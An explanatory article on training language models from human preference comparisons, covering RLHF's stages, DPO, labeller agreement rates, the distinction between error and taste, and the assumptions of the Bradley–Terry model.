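# Training language models from human preference comparisons: methods and design choices

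## How a language model learns from comparisons

Methods for training from preference comparisons adjust a language model that has already learned to write. People read two answers to the same request and pick the better one. A training procedure then uses many thousands of these picks to make the model more likely to produce the kind of answers people picked. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The October 2026 tutorial *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues) still lists it among the standard techniques, alongside supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation (DPO).

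A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "Learning" may be one token, or it may split into "learn" and "-ing". Given some text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A program draws one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until it draws a token that marks the end. The user's text is the prompt, and the text the model adds is the answer. Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives the probability of the whole answer, which researchers write as π(y | x), for answer y and prompt x. Here π is the model's probability distribution over answers to a prompt. Researchers call it the policy, a term from reinforcement learning, and training it moves probability from some answers to others.

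Pretraining, the first and largest part of training, teaches the model to predict the next token in a large body of text (more than 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3, according to Zeng and colleagues). A pretrained model continues text plausibly but does not necessarily answer prompts well. To improve its answers, developers use supervised fine-tuning, in which they collect prompts with good answers, usually from human writers, and train the model to make those answers more probable. A frozen copy of the fine-tuned model often serves as the reference model, and later training should not move the model too far from it. This later training uses preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt and two answers, one of which a judge has marked as chosen and the other as rejected.

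KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model. It is the average logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probability under the policy and its probability under the reference model, taken over answers sampled from the policy. It is measured in nats and is zero when the two distributions are identical.

### Why compare, when one could write or mark

People could teach a model more directly, by writing the ideal answer or by giving each answer a mark.

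Training a model on ideal answers requires people who can write them. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted a method for tasks where people can recognise good behaviour but can't demonstrate it. For example, they trained a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. Controlling its joints by hand through a backflip would be very hard, but almost anyone can tell which of two short clips looks more like a backflip.

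Imitation also has a weakness even when people can write good answers. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues point out in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) that supervised training gives a model no signal about which errors are serious. It treats both an invented fact and a different choice of synonym as departures from the human text. It also pulls the model towards every example in the dataset, including the bad ones.

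The main reason to ask people for comparisons rather than scores is that people make comparisons more consistently. Christiano and colleagues found consistent comparisons much easier to get than consistent scores, and *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) reports the same problem with text. Its experiments on synthetic tasks suggested that comparisons were almost as useful as scores. Some loss is to be expected, because a comparison doesn't record how much better the preferred answer was. Christiano and colleagues also ran tests in which a program that knew the true score stood in for the human. Learning from comparisons worked much better than learning from the scores themselves on robot tasks, but neither was consistently better on Atari video games.

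### Three stages and one Reddit post

The 2020 summarisation study by Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI illustrates the whole pipeline well because its task is so small. The team used Reddit posts whose writers had added a short summary, labelled "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"). In one post, a 20-year-old man asks for tips about his first ever date, which is the next day. He and a girl he met at a festival are going to cycle half an hour to the beach, and he doesn't know what to bring or what to do there. He had a girlfriend for three years, but they never went on dates. His summary begins, "First date after 3 years in a relationship, going to the beach, terrified."

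The first stage is supervised fine-tuning. The team trained a pretrained model to reproduce the summaries that posters wrote of their own posts. If this post had been in the training set, the model would have learned to make the man's own summary more probable, token by token. That summary is not very good, because a reader would think he was dating again after a break-up, but imitation gives it the same weight as a better one. The supervised model with 6.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, with "B" for billion from here on) summarised the post as a beach date with "a girl I met a few days ago" and questions about what to bring and do. This is accurate, but it leaves out that this is his first date, which is presumably why he is asking strangers for help.

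In the second stage, people compare summaries and the team trains a reward model on their choices. Stiennon and colleagues report no vote on the beach post, so suppose that a labeller (a paid judge) sees the supervised model's summary beside another that mentions the first date, and chooses the other, creating one preference pair. The reward model starts as a copy of the supervised model, but with a new final layer that outputs a single number instead of probabilities for the next token. It processes the post once with each summary to produce two scores, and training raises the chosen summary's score relative to the rejected one's. Under the Bradley–Terry model, only the difference between the scores determines the predicted chance that a labeller would choose one summary over the other. Because the overall level is arbitrary, the team shifted the scores so that the human-written summaries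 averaged zero.

The third stage is reinforcement learning. The policy also starts as a copy of the supervised model. It generates a summary, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) changes the policy so that high-scoring summaries become more probable. The team ran this loop for a million summaries. The reward model is needed because hired judges can make tens of thousands of comparisons, but they cannot score a million summaries during training.

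The policy's score is reduced by a penalty for moving away from the reference model. The weight on this penalty is β, and a larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference model. Stiennon and colleagues say the penalty discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single way of writing and keeps its summaries similar to those on which the reward model was trained. According to the appendix to *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, the final 6.7B policy was 14 nats from the supervised model. Since e¹⁴ is about 1.2 million, a typical summary from the policy was roughly a million times more probable under the policy than under the supervised model, which is a factor of about 1.3 per token for a summary of 48 tokens.

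For the beach post, the final policy's summary again mentions the first date. It opens "Going on my first ever date tomorrow, cycling to the beach", followed by a request for tips, an admission of nerves and a thank-you. At 28 words, it is the longest of the three summaries. The supervised model's has 25 words and the man's own has 21.

Developers can then repeat the second and third stages, collecting comparisons of the new policy's answers and training again. Stiennon and colleagues did this somewhat unsystematically, each time retraining on all the labels they had so far.

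DPO, introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), merges the last two stages into one. It uses an exact formula for the best policy in the third stage, given any reward and any β. Inverting this formula gives the reward for which a given policy would be the best. A policy therefore implies a score for every answer, based on how much more probable the answer is under the policy than under the reference model. Training can then directly widen the gap between the implied scores of the chosen and rejected summaries, with no separate reward model or reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that this also restrains the policy from drifting, because the formula includes the reference model. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) observes that people now use "RLHF" for several overlapping approaches, although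 strictly it is one kind of preference fine-tuning and the DPO family is another.

### From Thurstone to InstructGPT

The statistical methods for learning from comparisons are much older than language models. In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed his "law of comparative judgment", a model for recovering a scale from judgements about pairs, such as how heavy weights feel or how extreme people find various statements of opinion. In 1952 Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the version that most preference training now uses. It is closely related to the Elo rating system in chess, which uses the difference between two players' ratings to predict how often one will beat the other.

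Christiano and colleagues, at OpenAI and DeepMind, brought this model into modern reinforcement learning in 2017. Their labellers compared pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and took three to five seconds on average to choose. On eight simulated robot tasks, the method did nearly as well with 700 human comparisons as ordinary reinforcement learning did with the true score. The backflip took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time. Seven Atari games were harder. With 5,500 human comparisons, the method matched or beat ordinary reinforcement learning on some of them, but it never got past the first level of Qbert.

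Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to language models two years later, using a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Labellers picked the best of four texts. With 5,000 such choices, the researchers trained a model to continue stories in a given style, and people preferred its text to the original model's 86% of the time. The method worked less well for summarisation. After 60,000 choices, the models became what the researchers called "smart copiers", which copied whole sentences from the source and skipped the preamble. Labellers preferred the results to human-written summaries, but the researchers suspected that some labellers were using copying as a quick sign of accuracy. If so, the models had learned what the labellers preferred, but this was not the standard the researchers had intended.

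Stiennon and colleagues designed their 2020 study to avoid repeating the earlier problem. OpenAI reports that it hired about 80 contractors and paid them by the hour rather than by the number of summaries they judged. It also reports that it trained them, answered their questions in a shared chat room and monitored how often they agreed with the researchers. The team filtered the Reddit data to 123,169 posts with human-written summaries of 24 to 48 tokens, and collected 64,832 comparisons.

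The team measured how often labellers preferred each model's summary to the one written by the post's author. The 1.3B model trained with human feedback won 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. The 6.7B feedback model won about 70% of the time, but length accounted for some of those wins, because labellers tended to prefer longer summaries and the model's summaries had drifted towards the length limit. To correct for this, the team fitted a regression that predicted labellers' choices from the identity of the two models and the ratio of their summaries' lengths. With the lengths set equal, the 6.7B model still won about 65% of the time.

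These results are solid for what they compare, and a later reproduction on the Pythia family of models, *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), supports them. But the models were judged against summaries that Reddit users had written quickly, which are not hard to beat. The comparison with supervised learning is also uneven, because the feedback models benefited from thousands of hours of labellers' time, while the supervised models learned from summaries that already existed on Reddit. A fairer baseline would be a supervised model trained on summaries that careful writers had produced in the same number of hours, but the team did not build one because of the cost. The study therefore shows that comparisons add a great deal to imitation of ordinary text, but not whether they work better than spending the same hours on writing excellent examples.

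In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) extended the same approach beyond a single task. They applied it to GPT-3, then OpenAI's large general-purpose model, and called the result InstructGPT. About 40 contractors labelled the data. The supervised stage used some 13,000 prompts, the reward model 33,000 and the reinforcement learning 31,000. Labellers ranked between four and nine answers to a prompt instead of judging one pair at a time, so each ranking yielded multiple pairs.

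Labellers preferred the answers of the 1.3B InstructGPT model to those of the 175B GPT-3, a model more than a hundred times larger. When both models had 175B parameters, labellers chose InstructGPT in 85% of comparisons, give or take 3 points, and in 71% when GPT-3's prompt included a few worked examples. Many of the test prompts came from people who were already using earlier InstructGPT models, but the results barely changed on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3. They also barely changed when the judges were labellers who had produced none of the training data. Reinforcement learning for the largest model took 60 petaflop/s-days of compute, less than 2% of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3. The training lowered scores on several public language benchmarks, but Ouyang and colleagues recovered most of the loss by mixing some ordinary pretraining into the last stage.

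InstructGPT also changed what labellers judged. Summaries made up only about 4% of the prompts for its reward model, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%, including requests such as a short story about a bear who befriends a seal at the beach. Labellers had to guess what the customer who wrote the prompt wanted, and usually only one labeller judged each comparison. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the model had learned the preferences of the contractors, who followed the researchers' instructions and worked on prompts from OpenAI's customers.

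## When a comparison has a right answer

When two of the contractors who worked on InstructGPT judged the same pair of answers, they disagreed more than a quarter of the time. Whether one of them made a mistake depends on the task. If a prompt asks for 17 × 24 and the answers are 408 and 418, anyone who picks 418 is wrong. If it asks for a love poem, two readers can pick different poems without either being wrong.

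For some tasks, a program can check the answer. It can run code against unit tests, which compare the code's output for a given input with the expected output, or it can compare the result of a calculation with the known number. A score computed this way is called a verifiable reward. Nobody has to choose between answers, because the program marks each one as passing or failing. The check may be incomplete, since code can pass every test and still have a bug they don't cover.

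For other tasks nobody can write such a program, but the judges have a shared standard of quality, so a label can be mistaken. For example, someone who chose a summary without noticing that it invents a fact would change her mind once another person pointed this out. A plural task has no shared standard. Several answers are acceptable, or the better answer depends on who judges, and two people may still disagree after each has heard everything the other noticed.

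Summarisation and instruction following mostly have shared standards. Researchers often call the standard "ground truth", but in these tasks someone has to set it. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* describes summarisation as subjective and defines its "ground-truth task" as producing summaries that are as good as possible "according to our judgments". The researchers judged a summary by how faithfully it conveyed the post to someone who could read only the summary. They hired labellers because they could not make enough comparisons themselves, and they counted a label as accurate when it matched their own choice.

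"Ground truth" can also mean the labellers' majority vote, which may conflict with the standard the researchers set. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes such a conflict at the AI company Anthropic. The researchers told crowdworkers that "lying isn't helpful" and asked them to reward only answers that were both honest and helpful, but the crowdworkers still often preferred answers with broken web links. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), which tests whether AI assistants support their users' agency, rejects the majority vote altogether and states that crowdworkers are "not a source of ground truth on assistant behavior". Its researchers tended to side with their AI judge when it disagreed with the crowdworkers, a view that favours their benchmark because the benchmark relies on an AI judge.

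### Four comparisons

The post about the beach date gives an example of a mistake under a shared standard. In the post, the man asks the girl out, but a summary could wrongly say that she asks him out. The written rubric for accuracy required that a summary not mix people up, so a labeller who picks that summary over an otherwise identical correct one has made an error. Reward models can learn this part of the standard well. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* reports a test that compared human-written summaries with copies in which the roles were reversed. The 1.3B reward model scored the original higher 92.9% of the time, and the 6.7B model did so 97.2% of the time.

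The standard helps less when both summaries are accurate but one mentions the cycling and the other his nerves. The researchers gave labellers a list of qualities in rough order of importance, starting with whether the summary captured the essence of the post and ending with the summary's style. They told labellers there were no hard rules for trading one quality against another.

A program can check whether an answer keeps to a word limit, but a reader has to judge whether the text is any good. Ouyang and colleagues had labellers record, yes or no, whether an answer met explicit constraints such as a request for two paragraphs or less. Suppose the limit is 50 words, and a clear answer runs to 52 while a muddled one stops at 45. Only the muddled answer keeps to the limit, but the judges still need to agree on how much a small overrun matters.

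A comparison between two poems may have no right answer. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied pairs from two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, on which people disagreed. One prompt asks for a refried-bean recipe in the style of "Jabberwocky", Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem. One answer opens "In the mumbling pot where the sizzle-hiss plays" and the other "In a kitchen-bramble, where the skillets sing". A reader could fault a version that left out the beans, but if both versions are competent, she can only report which one she likes.

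Contested political questions add a difficulty because people care what others are told. In another MultiPref comparison, the user asks why Latinos are privileged. One answer is that Latinos, like everyone, have the capacity for both privilege and oppression. The other is that Latinos are not privileged. A reader can check any figures on income or schooling that an answer cites, but no figure settles what counts as privilege or how bluntly an assistant should contradict a user.

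A developer could write a policy for such questions, and trained labellers could apply it consistently. Their agreement would show that they had understood the policy, but not that the model's users accept it. The summarisation team thought that deciding what makes a good summary was fairly straightforward, but that researchers' labels are probably not an appropriate "gold standard" where people disagree about the right behaviour. In those cases they wanted members of the affected groups to help define good behaviour and to work as labellers.

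### How often judges agree

An agreement rate is hard to interpret unless you know who the judges were and what they compared. The best-known figures from the summarisation study come from pairs of summaries by a single supervised model, and they exclude pairs on which either judge was indifferent. Bai and colleagues mostly let crowdworkers use their own intuitions about what was helpful or harmful, and compared the workers' choices with those of Anthropic's researchers on about 320 pairs. Two newer sources are benchmarks. *RMB* (2024), which tests reward models, used students as annotators, and *HREF* (2024), which tests instruction following, had four annotators per pair.

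| Source | Who agreed with whom | Material | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | Labellers with researchers | Reddit summaries, one supervised model | 77% ± 2 |
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | Researchers with each other | The same kind of pairs | 73% ± 4 |
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | Labellers with each other | Reddit summaries, training data | 72% |
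| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | Labellers with each other | News summaries | 66.9% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Labellers who produced training data, with each other | Instruction following | 72.6% ± 1.5 |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Labellers who produced none, with each other | Instruction following | 77.3% ± 1.3 |
| Bai and colleagues | Researchers with crowdworkers | Dialogue, helpful and harmful | about 63% |
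| *RMB* | Annotators with each other | Helpfulness | 70% |
| *RMB* | Annotators with each other | Harmlessness | 86% |
| *HREF* | Each annotator with the others | Instruction following | 67.0% |

Random guessing between two answers would give 50%, so all these figures show some agreement, but not much. They can't be used to rank the teams, because the difficulty of the pairs matters at least as much as the skill of the judges. In the summarisation study, agreement ranged from about 65% when the weakest labellers compared two summaries by the same trained policy to about 85% when the best labellers compared a supervised model's summary with a human one. In *HREF* it ranged from 59.5% to 74.3% across types of instruction. Bai and colleagues suspected that their 320 pairs were unrepresentative, since their reward model also did several points worse on them than on the full test set.

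Some studies instead report κ (kappa), which is 0 when judges agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Zhang and colleagues give 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, using a version of κ that also accounts for how far apart two graded judgements are. *SHARD* (2026) reports 0.48 for helpfulness, from three crowdworkers on each of 50 pairs. These values can't be converted directly into the percentages in the table.

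### What 73% agreement implies

Suppose that every pair has one right answer, and that each of two judges finds it with probability p, independently of the other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate a is

a = p² + (1 − p)²

and, for judges who do better than chance,

p = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2.

With a = 0.73, the square root is 0.678 and p is 0.84. Two judges who agree 73% of the time may therefore each be right 84% of the time. They would both be right on about 70% of pairs and both wrong on about 3%. Anthropic's 63% agreement between researchers and crowdworkers would mean that each judge is right about 75% of the time, if the two groups are equally accurate.

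The summarisation data fit this picture quite well. On pairs that several labellers had judged, one labeller agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, and the majority of three labellers agreed with them 77% of the time. The formula predicts 78% for the majority if everyone errs independently at the same rate. In another test from the same study, labellers made small edits to improve summaries, and other people preferred the edited version 84.1% of the time. This matches the 84% figure partly by luck, since those pairs were of a different kind and an editor can be wrong about what improves a summary.

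If the researchers, who agreed with each other 73% of the time, were each right 84% of the time, then labellers who agreed with them 77% of the time must have been right about 90% of the time. The labellers would then have met the researchers' standard more often than the researchers did. The margins of error are wide enough for this gap to be chance, but it could also be real. If the standard is what people would choose after careful thought, their quick votes can miss it. The researchers' agreement rose to about 95% after they discussed the comparisons with each other. Discussion can correct oversights, though it can also make people conform.

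Stable differences in taste would explain 73% agreement equally well. Suppose that nobody makes mistakes, but that on each pair 84% of people consistently prefer one answer and 16% consistently prefer the other. Two people drawn at random agree with probability 0.84² + 0.16², which is again 73%. The majority of three people would again agree with a fourth more often than one person does, and by the same amount. So the rise from 72% to 77% is not evidence that there was a right answer. If the same people were in the minority on every pair, the pattern of votes across pairs would show this, but if the minority changes from pair to pair, one vote per person on each pair is not enough to distinguish error from taste.

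Agreement could also vary from pair to pair. If 54% of the pairs were toss-ups and people were unanimous on the other 46%, the overall rate would still be 73%.

*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) uses "noise" for unwanted variation that hides the true label, caused by things like lapses of attention or unclear guidelines, and "signal" for disagreement that comes from judges drawing on their own beliefs and experience. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) proposes the term "human label variation" for real disagreement, subjectivity and cases with more than one plausible answer, partly so that researchers stop treating them as defects.

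### Asking the same person twice

Asking the same person to judge a pair again, after she has forgotten it, helps distinguish random error from steady taste. If people err at random, she should repeat her choice only about 73% of the time. If they have steady tastes, she should repeat it nearly every time. A low repeat rate is therefore strong evidence against steady taste. A high rate doesn't prove that a disagreement is legitimate, because some errors also repeat. For example, a labeller who never checks links will make the same mistake both times.

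Few preference datasets include such repeats. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) is an exception. Its participants judged answers to questions they had put to ChatGPT themselves, so they could not misapply someone else's standard. Ten of them judged the same pairs again three days later, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. The figure was 74% when they had first called one answer "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better". The sample is tiny, and a change to "about the same" counted as a change, which lowers the numbers. Even so, the participants were not reporting fixed tastes.

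Other kinds of judgement are more stable. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two model answers were on a five-point scale and later rated some pairs again in reverse order. Every repeated rating was within one point of the first, whereas two different people's ratings of overall similarity were within one point of each other only 78.1% of the time. In *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022), annotators judged pictures again after five months. Their two sets of scores correlated at 0.788, compared with about 0.67 between different people. Both studies suggest lasting differences between people, and the picture study also shows noise in each person's own scores. Neither study had people choose the better answer, so neither gives the missing figure for preference pairs.

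Zhang and colleagues read the pairs on which annotators had disagreed. Not counting cases in which everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference, annotators disagreed about the better answer on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. On 11% and 15% of all pairs, respectively, some annotators strongly preferred one answer while others strongly preferred the other. The researchers then classified samples of these disagreements by cause, allowing more than one cause for each.

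| Some of the causes | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| A prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

The researchers concluded that most disagreement reflects individual preference rather than annotators' mistakes. This is good evidence that sensible people could disagree about these pairs, but weaker evidence that the annotators who disagreed had stable preferences, because the researchers inferred the causes from the texts and agreed with each other only moderately (κ of about 0.58). They would have seen the same result if every annotator had wavered over whether a long or a short answer was better. Some annotators evidently do waver. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), which recorded how annotators read, found more disagreement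 among those who went back and forth between the two answers at least twice.

The causes also show that people only partly share a standard for judging instruction following. Length and format matter as much for factual questions as for poems, and two people who accept the same facts can still want different amounts of detail.

### Whether the labels are preferences at all

Explaining a label as error or taste assumes that the judge had some view to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) doubt this assumption in the position paper *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. They identify three premises in standard RLHF: people have preferences about the answers, the labelling task captures those preferences, and combining many labels recovers the true signal. They concentrate on the first two because other researchers had already criticised the third.

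They cite survey research against the premise that a preference exists. In a 1964 study of public opinion, Philip Converse found that many people gave essentially random answers when asked the same political question months apart. They seemed to have no opinion, but answered anyway. Ghafouri and colleagues found similar behaviour in PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of model answers. One person rated the same exchange, a "Hello" and a friendly offer of help, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers examined 44 cases in which someone had given an identical answer two scores at least 15 points apart. They judged that the person had no preference in 25 of these cases and had constructed one on the spot in 14.

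The researchers selected these 44 cases for being inconsistent, so the cases show what inconsistency can look like but not how common missing preferences are. The cases also use scores on a 100-point scale, and people give scores less consistently than they make comparisons.

The best defence of the premise is that a preference can be probabilistic. Someone who picks A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, and a model can learn that. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this defence for preferences that people construct on the spot, but argue that it fails where people have no preference or where their choices follow irrelevant features such as wording and order. Their argument seems stronger for irrelevant features. If people without a preference choose at random, their votes split evenly, and the reward model learns that the two answers are about equally good. This wastes labels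 but does not push the policy in a wrong direction. However, people without a preference may instead rely on a cue such as length, and then their votes push the policy towards that cue.

PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were, provides evidence against the premise that the task captures the preference. One person rated a request for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 out of 100, and rated a differently worded request for much the same thing 0. Across three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, 16.7% of people's paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. The preferences that researchers infer from ratings also differ significantly from those they infer from rankings, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). Judges may also understand the question differently.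 One may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Each can apply her own meaning consistently, so asking them again would not expose the problem.

This premise has a good defence when labellers share a standard. Researchers can write down what "better" means, train people to apply it and check their choices against agreed examples. Evidence also suggests that the result does not depend on a few individuals. Ouyang and colleagues split their labellers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the held-out group's choices 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the groups they were trained on. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many comparisons with clear differences in quality probably meet their conditions. Their PluriHarms evidence concerns something harder, since it consists of moral ratings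 of prompts rather than choices between answers.

Combining labels recovers the right answer if one exists and the labellers' errors are independent. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that the errors bias the result. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts about 13 points more harmful than the other half, and removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The rating scale may explain part of the link between consistency and higher harm ratings, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or down-weighting inconsistent annotators would improve a reward model. In the summarisation study, leaving out the labellers who agreed least with others did not help, and keeping even low-confidence labels worked better than dropping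 them.

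## Turning choices into scores: the Bradley–Terry model

Labels that conflict this often can still train a reward model, provided the training treats each choice as partly a matter of chance. The Bradley–Terry model does this by giving every answer a positive strength. The chance that A beats B is A's share of their combined strength, so an answer with three times its rival's strength wins three times in four. Reward models output scores, which can be negative, so researchers usually write each strength as e raised to the power of a score r, as Lambert explains. The formula then becomes

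P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The logistic function σ turns any gap between scores into the probability that people choose A. A gap of 0 gives 50%, 0.5 gives 62%, 1 gives 73% and 2 gives 88%. The gap is the natural logarithm of the odds that people choose A (the "log-odds").

The score gap therefore measures how reliably people choose A, not how much better A is. If two summaries are identical except for one typo, nearly everyone will pick the clean one, so the model has to give it a much higher score.

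To fit the scores, a developer minimises the average over all preference pairs of

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

This is the negative log-likelihood, which is higher the less probability the model gave to the judge's actual choice. It is 0.13 when the chosen answer leads by 2, 0.69 when the two are level and 2.13 when the chosen answer trails by 2. Each training step raises the chosen answer's score relative to the other's in proportion to the probability the model gave to the opposite choice, so the worst-predicted pairs have the most influence. If 73 of 100 judges choose A, the loss is lowest when A leads by about 1. If all 100 choose A, the loss keeps falling however large A's lead grows. This is ordinary logistic regression on score differences, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out.

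### Scores have no zero

Since only score differences matter, the overall level is arbitrary for each prompt separately. Suppose a reward model gives two summaries of the beach post scores of 3 and 2, and two answers to a coding question scores of 1 and −1. Adding 10 to both summaries' scores would fit the labels equally well, so the original scores don't show that the better summary beats the better piece of code. There is also no particular score that marks an answer as acceptable. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) tries to fix this weakness with labels of absolute quality.

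The free constant in each prompt's scores does not affect the ideal outcome of reinforcement learning, because the policy only chooses among answers to the same prompt. Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, shows that the best policy within a given KL limit stays the same when all the rewards for a prompt shift by the same amount. But a developer who wants to discard every answer below some threshold needs scores that are comparable across prompts. One option is to assume that a standard answer to each prompt, such as a human-written summary, is equally good for every prompt, and subtract its score from the others.

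In practice a single network scores the answers to all prompts, and it tends to score similar texts similarly. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) explain in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that ranking N separate items from random comparisons takes at least on the order of N log N comparisons, but a typical preference dataset has only N/2, since each answer appears once. Learning works only because the network predicts scores from features that many texts share. Sun and colleagues prove that, under smoothness conditions, the learned scores approach the true ones up to an additive constant.

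They also recommend asking judges to compare answers to different prompts. The gaps between these answers would be larger on average, so judges should make fewer mistakes. That follows from their assumptions, which include that a judge can place a poem and a bug fix on the same scale. It is hard to see what shared standard she would use.

### What the formula takes for granted

Sun and colleagues spell out assumptions that yield the formula. Every answer has a fixed score. A judge perceives each score with some personal error and picks the answer whose score seems higher. The difference between the two errors follows the same logistic distribution for every pair of answers.

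Giving each answer a single score requires more than a consistent ranking. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, each score gap is about 1, so A must be about 2 points above C and beat it about 88% of the time. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) gives the general test that scores can reproduce a set of win rates exactly if and only if the log-odds sum to zero around every loop of comparisons.

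Xing applied this test to Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between the answers of two anonymous chatbots. Dropping ties and rarely compared pairs left 15,001 votes on 32 chatbots. The cyclic part, which no scores can reproduce, made up 4.2% of the squared variation in the log-odds. Sampling noise alone would produce 2.5% on average and would exceed 3.5% only one time in twenty. The assumption therefore fails, but only slightly. After allowing for noise, using single scores loses about 0.0013 bits per vote, out of a possible one bit. This supports using single scores to rank chatbots, but it is weaker evidence about rival answers to one prompt, because each chatbot's record averages over many prompts and voters.

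The formula also assumes that an answer's score does not depend on the answer it is compared with, which can easily be false. For example, a reader may miss an invented date in one summary when the other is vague, but notice it when the other gives the correct date. An answer's position on the screen can also affect the choice. Since 1977, statisticians have had a version of the model with a term for presentation order, according to *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026).

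The formula also has no term for the labeller, so it treats errors and differences in taste alike. Labellers differ in accuracy, and some extensions, such as the one in *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026), estimate each labeller's reliability along with the scores. Differences in taste are harder to handle because a single score averages over them.

The exact shape of the logistic curve matters little, at least compared with Thurstone's model, which assumes normally distributed errors. After rescaling, the two curves always differ by less than one percentage point. The difference is noticeable only in how often upsets occur when scores are far apart. At a gap of 5, the weaker answer wins about once in 150 comparisons under Bradley–Terry and once in 600 under the rescaled normal model.

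DPO assumes the logistic curve, and it can do worse when the true curve is very different. Kallus simulated judges who hardly notice small differences. In the most extreme setting, a score gap of 1 gave a 56% win rate and a gap of 2 gave 94%. DPO did well when the true curve was logistic and worse as it moved away from that shape. A small experiment with a 0.6B language model showed the same pattern. *Sign-SZPO* (2025) also reports that most methods built on the logistic curve did much worse when the true curve was a straight line. All these judges were simulated, so the experiments show the effect of assuming the wrong curve, but not that people's choices depart from the logistic one.

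Sun and colleagues argue that the exact curve is unnecessary, because a reward model only has to put answers in the right order. That is true when a developer samples several answers and keeps the best. But in reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, the size of the gaps between scores also matters, because the policy is trained to balance reward against the penalty for moving away from the reference model. Two reward models that rank answers identically can therefore produce different policies.

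### A cycle that no scores can fit

Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two times in three. The log-odds of each win are 0.69, so they sum to 2.08 around the loop. In the Bradley–Terry model, log-odds are differences between scores and must sum to zero around any loop, so no scores can match these win rates.

The loss still has a definite minimum, where the model predicts as many wins for each answer as that answer actually had. Here every answer wins 200 times against one rival and 100 times against the other, so each has 300 wins in 600 comparisons. The best fit therefore gives all three the same score and predicts a 50% win rate for every pair.

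The fitted Bradley–Terry model has a loss of 0.693 per comparison, whereas a model that knew the true win rates would reach 0.637. More labels would not close this gap. The fitted scores would be the same if judges had chosen at random, so a reward model cannot distinguish a strong cyclic preference from indifference.

Win rates can form a cycle even when every judge is consistent. If one judge ranks the answers A > B > C, another B > C > A, and a third C > A > B, their votes produce exactly these win rates. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) uses the same idea to explain cycles in language models' choices.

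### The closest fit depends on what judges compared

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) starts from the data instead of assuming that true scores exist. Scores can represent the data exactly if each answer to a prompt has a positive number h such that, for every pair of answers A and B, the number of times A beat B divided by the number of times B beat A equals h(A)/h(B). The score is then the logarithm of h.

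One way to guarantee that the Bradley–Terry model holds is to draw the chosen and rejected answers from separate sources, independently given the prompt. An answer's score is then the logarithm of the ratio of its probability among chosen answers to its probability among rejected ones. Pukdee and colleagues warn that the model may be wrong when this independence fails badly, for example when someone writes the chosen answer by editing the rejected one. But independence is not necessary, because when a judge picks between two sampled answers, the chosen and rejected answers generally depend on each other even if her choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula perfectly. The result is therefore more useful for building synthetic data than for testing existing data.

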